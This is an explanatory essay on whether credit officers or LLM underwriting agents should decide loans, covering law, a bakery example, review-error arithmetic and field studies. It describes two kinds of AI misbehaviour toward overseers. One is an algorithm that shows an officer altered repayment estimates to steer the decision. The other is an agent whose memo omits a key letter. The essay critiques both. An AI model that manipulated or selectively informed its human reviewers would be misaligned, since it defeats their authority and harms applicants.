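Some federal programmes add their own conditions. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, does not let lenders refuse a borrower solely because of a rating from the agency's automated scorecard. An underwriter must first assess the application by hand.

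California comes closest to defining a human decision. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover lending. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Otherwise, the lender must generally notify applicants in advance. It must generally also let them opt out, unless they can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

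These regulations won't apply to most consumer loans from banks, because California's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial-privacy law already covers. The federal law doesn't cover business loans, so the regulations may give more protection to the bakery's owner than to someone borrowing for a family car.

Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, let people appeal adverse lending decisions made by AI, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators have since postponed the law and sought to narrow it, so a lender in Colorado should check the current text rather than summaries of the 2024 version.

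### The argument for human authority

Since the law often leaves the choice to the lender, human authority needs a justification of its own. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Someone has to answer for a loan decision.
2. Deciding well can require knowledge that isn't in the loan file.
3. An applicant must be able to contest the decision before someone who can change it.

Therefore, the argument goes, a credit officer should have final authority over loan decisions.

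#### Accountability

A bank can dismiss an officer for reckless lending, and a regulator can ban one from the industry. Neither has a comparable way to hold an AI agent responsible. An officer still doesn't have to decide every loan, because managers who approve the criteria for automatic approvals can be held responsible for the loans that meet them.

This works for a rules engine because managers can read the criteria before approving them. They can't list in advance everything an LLM agent might treat as important in a loan file, so if they approve the agent, they must answer for judgments they haven't seen. The accountability premise therefore gives a bank more reason to restrict agents than to restrict fixed rules.

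Appointing an officer can also create the appearance of accountability. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Ben Green, who studied governments' use of algorithms and argues that people cannot perform the oversight policies expect of them. In his view, such policies can make faulty algorithms seem legitimate, and institutions should bear the main responsibility for oversight. In a bank, the managers who chose the agent would then answer for its mistakes along with the officer.

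#### Knowledge outside the file

The officer may know that roadworks closed the bakery's street, or that every shop there loses money in February. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that an officer should consider circumstances such as a recent job change or temporary hardship.

The agent can often ask about such things too, but an applicant may not know which facts would help, and an officer who has lent in the town for ten years may think of a question that the agent would not. An officer in a distant office who reads only the memo lacks this advantage. This premise therefore supports giving the decision to someone who knows the business or can speak to the owner.

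#### The ability to contest

An applicant who believes the bank misread a tax return needs to reach someone who can correct the result. An appeal can provide that even if a machine made the original decision, so this need alone doesn't require an officer to decide first, unless so few applicants appeal that most mistakes would stand.

#### People are also biased

Officers can discriminate, get tired or misjudge an applicant by their face. Removing officers might make the treatment of applicants more consistent. A bank can also test an agent with thousands of matched applications, which it could never do with an officer.

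But a consistent agent also repeats its errors, so its bias affects every application the bank receives, not just those on one officer's desk. The objection is a good reason to test officers' decisions as well as the agent's. It doesn't show that the agent should decide alone or, consistent with the evidence on human review, that adding an officer will help.

#### Many loans are already automatic

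Software already decides most unsecured consumer loans, and often no one complains. So requiring a person to decide every loan would reverse decades of practice and probably make small loans slower and more expensive.

Most of that experience comes from scores and rules that lenders can keep unchanged and test against thousands of repaid and defaulted loans. It is little evidence of how well an agent reads a letter and decides how much weight to give it. A bank can therefore reasonably let a scorecard approve credit cards without letting an agent refuse the bakery a loan.

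### Six hard cases

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a way to match human oversight to risk. They illustrate it with scenarios but do not test it. They rate the system's influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. The second rating depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, and on whether anyone would detect the error in time. They rate loan approval high on both and give the final decision to a loan officer or risk manager. Elsewhere, however, they ask only that a person validate credit approvals, which could mean just signing off on the system's decision.

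The detection criterion separates approvals from refusals, although the scenario treats all loan decisions alike. A bank that wrongly approves a loan finds out when the borrower stops paying, but it may never find out that it wrongly refused one.

#### A small approval within policy

A florist with a debt service coverage ratio of 1.60 asks for $15,000 and meets every written criterion. If an officer's time costs $80 an hour, an hour's review would cost about 0.5% of the loan, and the officer would rarely have anything to add. A rules engine can approve the loan using figures that the agent extracted.

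The main danger is a wrong figure. Reconciling the accounts and reviewing random files would help more than a signature on every file. An approval can also do harm, since a florist who can't repay a loan may lose the shop.

#### A refusal

If the agent recommends refusing the bakery, an officer should decide, because the agent may have missed the roadworks letter.

A lender that receives a million credit card applications can't have an officer decide every refusal. It could use a fixed rule or a validated score to refuse applicants, provided they can easily get a person to reconsider. Offering that reconsideration is generally a legal duty in the EU and the UK when the decision is fully automated, while in the US it is mostly good practice.

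#### An exception to policy

Suppose the officer wants to lend to the bakery at 1.20 because the closure was temporary. The managers who set the minimum at 1.25 did not authorise that loan in advance, so only someone with authority to grant exceptions can approve it. If an agent could grant exceptions, it would in effect be changing the bank's policy with each one.

The agent can still find the facts that support an exception. If the same kind of exception keeps recurring, managers may turn it into a rule, for instance by accepting 1.20 after a documented closure of less than two months. Software could then apply the rule, because managers would have approved the criteria.

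#### A suspected forgery

If a detector flags the bakery's tax return, the agent can pause the application and request the filed return from the tax authority, since it can do both without accusing the owner of anything. It should not refuse the loan, because most files that such detectors flag may well be genuine.

A fraud specialist should judge whether the document is false, and the officer should then decide the loan. This division keeps an officer who wants to close the deal from dismissing the warning. If the bank refuses the loan only because it could not verify the income, a US notice should give that as the reason, not insufficient cash flow.

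#### A large business loan

Several hours of an officer's time cost almost nothing compared with the possible loss on a $5 million loan to a regional bakery chain. Under the bank's own limits, such a loan will usually go to a senior officer or a committee. Each committee member needs access to the evidence, or they may all approve the same memo without checking it.

The law does the least to keep humans in charge of decisions on company loans, because Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act's credit rules mostly don't cover such loans. Human authority over the largest loans therefore depends on the bank's policy and on supervisors, who care more about the bank's survival than about the borrower's right to a hearing.

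#### An agent that chose the facts

The officer in this case is experienced, has an hour for the file, is free to overrule the agent and is accountable for the loan. But the agent's memo omits the roadworks letter. The officer refuses the loan and believes the decision was their own.

Here the officer lacks only the evidence, but that is enough to undermine the decision. Access to the documents only partly solves this, because an officer who doesn't know the letter exists has no reason to look for it. The agent should list every document it received, including those it left out of the memo. The bank could also give a second officer some of the same files without the memos. If the two officers often reach different decisions, the memos may be influencing the outcome more than the bank intended.

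### Who should decide

The table gives the recommended decision-maker for each case, based on the arguments above. A bank's own policy or local law may require stricter rules.

| Case | Decision-maker | Legal duty | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small approval within policy | Rules engine, using criteria that managers approved | EU and UK: safeguards for people if fully automated. US federal law: no human decision-maker | Reconcile the figures and review random files |
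| Refusal | Officer, if an agent weighed the file. A fixed rule or validated score may refuse high-volume consumer applications | EU and UK: generally a right to human intervention for people if fully automated. US: true, specific reasons, but no human decision-maker | Offer every refused applicant a review by someone who can reverse the decision |
| Exception to policy | Officer or committee with authority over exceptions | No general duty in the EU, UK or US to use a person for exceptions as such | Let the agent gather evidence but not grant exceptions |
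| Suspected forgery | Fraud specialist for the document, officer for the loan | The same duties as for any refusal | Obtain the record from its source before refusing |
| Large business loan | Senior officer, committee or board, under the bank's limits | EU and UK rules on automated decisions generally don't protect companies. US: reasons, or how to obtain them | Give each decision-maker the original file |
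| Agent chose the facts | Officer, after seeing the original file. Until then, treat the decision as the agent's | UK: meaningful human involvement, or the safeguards for automated decisions apply. EU: regulators take a similar view. US federal law: no equivalent | List omitted documents and have a second officer decide some files without the memo |

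## Whether human review corrects the machine's errors

A credit officer who makes the final decision will correct some of the agent's wrong recommendations and reverse some of its right ones. This review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the mistaken reversals.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An officer reviews every file, catches 40% of the wrong recommendations and reverses 4% of the 950 right ones. (The figures are invented.) The officer misses 30 errors and adds 38:

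(50 − 20) + (0.04 × 950) = 68

The bank would have had 50 errors without any review. With e for the share of recommendations that are wrong, c for the share of those that the officer catches and r for the share of right ones that the officer reverses, review reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × r

Here the officer corrects a machine error in 2.0% of all cases but reverses a correct recommendation in 3.8%. To break even, the officer would have to catch 76% of the errors or reverse only about 2.1% of the correct recommendations.

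The same officer would reduce errors if the agent were worse. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the officer would correct 80 of them and wrongly reverse 32 of the other 800, leaving 152 errors. Review breaks even when the agent's error rate is r ÷ (c + r), where c is the share of wrong recommendations the officer corrects and r is the share of right ones the officer reverses. Here that is about 9%. If a vendor's update cuts the agent's error rate from 20% to 5%, an officer who works exactly as before will start adding more errors than they remove.

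Researchers measure the two failures separately. *From Text to Trust*, a 2025 study of people making decisions with AI help, defines overreliance as the share of wrong AI decisions that a person follows, and underreliance as the share of right ones that the person does not follow. The officer in the example has 60% overreliance and only 4% underreliance. Underreliance still causes more of the officer's errors, because the AI makes 19 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

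When the only choices are to approve or refuse, the condition is met exactly when more than half of the officer's overrides are right. In the example, 20 of 58 overrides (34%) are right. A bank can easily count its overrides, but it can't tell which of the overrides that led to a refusal were right.

### When one error costs more than another

Counting errors gives a bad loan and a lost customer the same weight. Suppose a wrong approval costs the bank $20,000 and a wrong refusal costs it $2,000 in lost profit. If the agent's 50 errors are split evenly between the two and the officer corrects ten of each, the corrections save $220,000. The net value of the review also depends on which correct recommendations the officer reverses.

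| | Officer reverses 38 right approvals | Officer reverses 38 right refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the new errors | $76,000 | $760,000 |
| Net effect on the bank | $144,000 gain | $540,000 loss |
| Wrong approvals after review | 15 | 53 |
| Wrong refusals after review | 53 | 15 |

Both officers leave 68 errors. The cautious officer's review makes money for the bank, even after the $60,000 cost of the officer's time (45 minutes a file at $80 an hour), but it also more than doubles the number of reliable applicants the bank refuses. A bank that judged the review by its own profit would consider it a success and overlook the harm to those applicants.

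### Why a better agent can get a worse review

Automation bias lowers c, the share of errors the officer catches. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises r. It leads people to distrust a machine's advice even when following it would improve their results.

Automation bias may get worse as agents improve. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a reviewer gains less from effort and attention as the AI gets better, so a very good system can produce worse final decisions than a mediocre one. For example, if an agent makes 80 errors in 1,000 files and an alert officer catches 60% of them and reverses nothing by mistake, 32 errors remain. If a better agent makes only 50 errors but the officer pays less attention and catches 10% of them, 45 remain.

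### Laboratory experiments

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey, describes three principles that Ben Green and Yiling Chen proposed for people who make decisions with an algorithm's help. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should correctly judge both the algorithm's accuracy and their own, and rely on the algorithm accordingly. They should use it without bias based on race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

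In 2019 Green and Chen had people recruited online estimate the risk of default on loans with the help of a risk score. The score could improve their predictions, but they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. The participants were not credit officers, and the study predates LLM agents, so it is mainly of historical interest.

A later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow the advice of an AI that discriminated as that of one designed to be fair, so adding a person did not remove the discrimination. With the fair AI, choices were less biased by gender but still reflected the participants' own biases.

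No published experiment seems to have tested credit officers who make decisions with an LLM's advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence, from a controlled experiment in which 308 participants answered objective questions with an LLM's help. Participants relied on the LLM more when it explained its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

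A credit memo is a long explanation, so it may well lower both the officer's catch rate (c) and the rate of wrong reversals (r). That would not necessarily be bad. If the memo cut the catch rate from 40% to 20% and wrong reversals from 4% to 1%, about 50 errors would remain, the same number as with no review, so the review would add only cost. The effect in lending is hard to predict because other studies of explanations conflict, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes in introducing an experiment on fact-checking.

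Experts in other fields have also struggled to combine their judgment with a machine's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, but contextual information did. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) cites an experiment in which clinicians chose antidepressants no more accurately with algorithmic recommendations than without them. Both groups did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

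### Car loans: people or software

The largest field experiment in lending compared human underwriters with software but did not test human review of the software's decisions. In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting and randomly assigned each application to the software or to a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analyses about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

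Profit was 26.4% on the human underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's, a relative improvement of 10.2%. The software's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. The software charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, which accounts for some of the extra profit. But higher payments should make default more likely, so the higher rate alone can't explain why fewer borrowers defaulted.

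Underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. The lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, and lenders compete for each car loan by bidding. An underwriter could therefore try to win a risky borrower's business by offering a good price on a loan just under that threshold. Human underwriters did charge less for loans just below it, and they took riskier borrowers there. After 36 months, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans.

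The rest seems to come from complexity. *Rise of the Machines*, in the version *Management Science* published in 2025, reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, people did much worse, while the software's performance stayed fairly stable. Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the human underwriters had simplified guidelines for weighing factors such as credit score and income. The comparison is therefore partly between software and a rough set of rules.

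This experiment is good evidence that software can replace underwriters in car lending. But nobody reviewed the software's decisions, so the experiment doesn't measure how many of the software's errors an underwriter would have caught.

### Trade credit: adjusting the machine's limit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing human review. They studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with an instruction to use it if they had private information about the customer.

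Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommended limits than the control group did, and their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more. This benefit was detectable only among very opaque customers, private companies with neither public accounts nor social media. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had more credit risk but also larger sales orders. They may have knowingly accepted the risk to win business, a choice that a model trained only to predict late payment would classify as a mistake.

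The bakery resembles the opaque customers. Its accounts are private, and an officer who knows about the roadworks has information that no credit bureau holds. But a supplier that delivers flour every week probably knows more about the bakery than a bank that sees it once a year. The trial also covered only three months after the slider appeared, and suppliers in the control group still had some freedom to depart from the recommended limits. (Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.)

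### Small-business loans: an officer after the AI

A lending company in Zhejiang, China, has the arrangement most like the bakery's. It went from human decisions to full automation in 2021 and brought officers back in mid-2023. Its AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

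Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 of these loans, which 24 officers had approved in 2024. The officers lent more than the AI recommended, at lower rates and for longer. Average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But the officers raised profit as a share of the amount lent by only 0.2 percentage points on average, and they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

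The AI's profit is an estimate, because borrowers whose terms were changed by an officer never received a loan on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assume that these borrowers would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms. They also had no data on refused applications, and the company told them that officers rarely refuse a loan that the AI approves. The study therefore provides evidence about how officers change a loan's terms, but little about whether they stop bad loans.

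Officers added more value when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as the borrower's business prospects or an explanation of a lawsuit. Such notes were associated with a gain of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Officers did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours or around national holidays. They also did worse when they asked for figures the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, and one officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model".

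In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Information from the meetings then became more valuable, and conflicts of interest did less damage. But the harm associated with algorithm aversion and fatigue grew, perhaps because officers who are held responsible for defaults feel a stronger urge to change the AI's recommendations.

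### Disagreeing at the right time

In another field experiment, human evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either alone. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, gave evaluators either limited or rich information about loan applicants, and either showed or hid the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen overrides, and that too much disagreement with the machine made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the machine's reasons made their overrides better targeted, but not much more frequent. These overrides mostly corrected wrong refusals and did not significantly increase risky approvals. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a similar result from an Asian microloan company, where evaluators did much better when they had both plentiful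 information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

The most useful cue was what Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction, when the factors an algorithm highlights are inconsistent. If software rejected a bakery's loan application but listed its steady sales and clean payment record as the main factors, an officer would have good reason to review the decision.

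Kim and colleagues found that inconsistencies protected people from wrong answers. An LLM's fluent memo may remove this cue, because a memo that recommends refusal will tend to mention a low coverage ratio and play down steady sales. A bank could preserve some of the cue by showing the credit score's factors and the rules engine's result next to the memo, unedited by the agent.

### Why the results differ

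| Study | What people did | What they could know that the machine did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Underwrote car loans without the software | Probably little | Software earned more and had fewer defaults |
| Costello and colleagues | Adjusted a recommended credit limit | Their own dealings with the customer | Lower credit risk, but only for very opaque customers |
| Chen and colleagues | Set the final terms after an interview | What the applicant said in the meeting | Small average gain, with about 43% of loans made worse |
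| Wang and colleagues | Evaluated applications with an algorithm | When the algorithm's reasons conflicted | Better than people or the algorithm alone |

The clearest difference is that the people who did well knew something the machine did not, while those who did badly worked from much the same application as the machine. This also fits the finding that context helped radiologists more than predictions did.

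Incentives can cancel that advantage. A car-loan underwriter who wants to win a bid and an officer who is behind on approvals both have reasons to lend that are unrelated to the borrower and that a better memo would not remove.

The type of loan matters partly because it determines how much private information there is. A car loan is a standard product, and the underwriter will probably never meet the borrower, while a bakery's prospects may depend on the street it is on. But the car underwriters did worst on complex files, which were hard because they required weighing many recorded facts at once. Machines are good at that, so a complicated loan doesn't automatically give the officer an advantage.

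There is less evidence on the effect of expertise. Chen and colleagues excluded officers who had approved fewer than 100 loans, and the remaining officers were too similar to compare experienced ones with inexperienced ones. Their results do show that experience does not protect officers from tiredness or overconfidence.

The systems in the car-loan, trade-credit and Chinese studies scored borrowers from data. An underwriting agent can also read documents such as an accountant's letter about roadworks, which removes some of the officer's advantage. But it can also misread a bank statement or count a transfer as sales, and an officer with the original document could catch those errors. It is therefore unclear whether an officer helps more or less with an agent than with a scorecard.

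### Designs for review

The table sorts review designs by how far researchers have tested them on lending decisions.

| Design | Evidence from lending |
|---|---|
| Show the reasons for the recommendation | Field experiments with loan evaluators |
| Let lenders adjust a recommended limit | Randomised trial in trade credit |
| Judge officers on loan quality as well as volume | Before-and-after comparison at one lender |
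| Limit each officer's caseload | Worse results at busy times, but no trial of a limit found |
| Decide before seeing the recommendation | No lending trial found |
| Send only uncertain cases to people | Proposed, with no lending trial found |
| Put a warning flag on uncertain recommendations | Proposed, with no lending trial found |
| Plant known errors among the files | No lending trial found |

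#### Deciding first

If an officer reads the bakery's documents and writes down a provisional decision before opening the agent's memo, the memo can't influence that decision. The memo then serves as a second opinion, and if the two disagree, the file needs more attention. The officer may still defer to the memo too easily after reading it, so the bank should record both the provisional and final decisions.

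This design saves the least time, since the officer has to do the full analysis. A bank could reserve it for large loans and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also let the bank measure how often the memo changes officers' minds, and in which direction.

#### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If the agent can flag its doubtful recommendations, officers can concentrate on those. Suppose that it flags 200 of the 1,000 files in the first example, and that these contain 35 of the 50 errors. The same officer would correct 14 of those errors and wrongly reverse about 7 correct recommendations. Reviewing only this fifth of the files would leave 43 errors, compared with 68 when the officer reviews all of them.

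Review reduces the total number of errors here because the error rate among the reviewed files is 17.5%, above the officer's break-even point of 9%. If the uncertainty measure were useless and picked 200 files at random, they would contain about 10 errors. The officer would correct 4 and add about 8, raising the total to 54. Even with the good measure, 15 errors remain in the files that nobody reviews. Since an LLM's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it has read a value correctly, a bank would have to test any such measure on its own files.

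#### Withholding the recommendation or flagging it

Once a recommendation counts as uncertain, the bank can hide it from the officer or show it with a warning. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call these selective abstention and selective friction, and compare them under UK law. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. H is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. With a threshold of 0.72, the system would treat every applicant with an estimate between about 0.2 and 0.8 as uncertain.

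Withholding the recommendation prevents the officer from copying it, but also discards whatever information it contained. This approach assumes that officers do better alone on difficult files, but the car-loan experiment suggests they do worse. A flag keeps the information, but officers may treat it as a reason to refuse the loan, or ignore it if it appears on every third file.

#### How overrides can add discrimination

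Models' predictions tend to be less certain for applicants from groups with thin or incomplete credit records. A uniform certainty threshold can therefore send a larger share of these applicants to manual review, which is slower and less consistent. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act unless the lender can justify it. They consider flagging uncertain predictions easier to defend than withholding them, because every applicant goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction.

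Flagging uncertain recommendations carries its own risk. Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about officers refusing applicants whom the model recommended approving but flagged as uncertain. Suppose the model recommends approving 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It flags 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and officers refuse one in five flagged applicants from either group.

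| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals recommended | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged applicants refused | 20 | 60 |

In this invented example, officers treat flagged applicants from both groups alike, yet three times as many people in B as in the other group lose a loan that the model would have given them. If officers were also quicker to doubt applicants from B and refused 30% of those flagged, 90 people in B would lose such a loan. A matched test of the model alone would detect neither problem.

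*Unequal Uncertainty* is a legal argument about a hypothetical credit model and includes no experiment. It cites a study as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged, but that study appears to concern bail judges. The direct evidence from lending is mixed. Lu and Zhang found less gender bias when evaluators had good information and explanations, while professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. A bank should therefore compare approval rates between groups before and after review, and examine overrides towards approval and towards refusal separately.

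Officers can't see a pattern in their own overrides from single files, because each refusal may look reasonable. For *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues worked with six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank to design a screen for examining a model's fairness. A similar screen for overrides would show officers that pattern.

#### Adjusting the recommendation to the officer

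Xu and Dean analyse an algorithm that learns how a particular officer reacts to its recommendations and adjusts them to produce the intended decision. In their example, a loan manager who sees a repayment chance of 80% acts as if it were 67%. If the algorithm reports 94% instead, the manager acts as if the chance were 80%.

An agent could correct an officer's known bias by altering the estimate it shows, but Xu and Dean's model of this is purely theoretical and assumes that the algorithm knows the right decision. If the agent is wrong, it will steer the officer to the wrong answer just as effectively. The officer would also no longer see the true estimate, so the bank could hardly claim that the officer had final authority. Officers who noticed the manipulation would discount the numbers, and in the model the algorithm can then convey only a rough range.

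#### Planted errors and caseload limits

A bank can measure c, the share of the agent's errors that an officer catches, directly by adding files with known mistakes to the officer's queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray screening. The mistakes should resemble the agent's own, such as counting an owner's transfer as sales, and software must intercept the files before anyone receives a decision. If an officer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

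The bank also has to measure r, using files where the recommendation is known to be right. This takes more files, because small differences matter more. The bank would need about 400 files to distinguish an officer who wrongly reverses 4% of right recommendations from one at the break-even rate of 2.1%. A programme that planted only errors would reward officers for overriding more often and would not count the 38 right recommendations they wrongly reversed.

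The argument for limiting caseloads is that people seem to do worse work when rushed, as at peak hours in China and on busy days in *Making Sense of Soft Information*. At 45 minutes per file, an officer can review about ten in an eight-hour day. No trial has established whether ten is the right number, but a bank can find out by planting test files and comparing each officer's catch rate on quiet and busy days.
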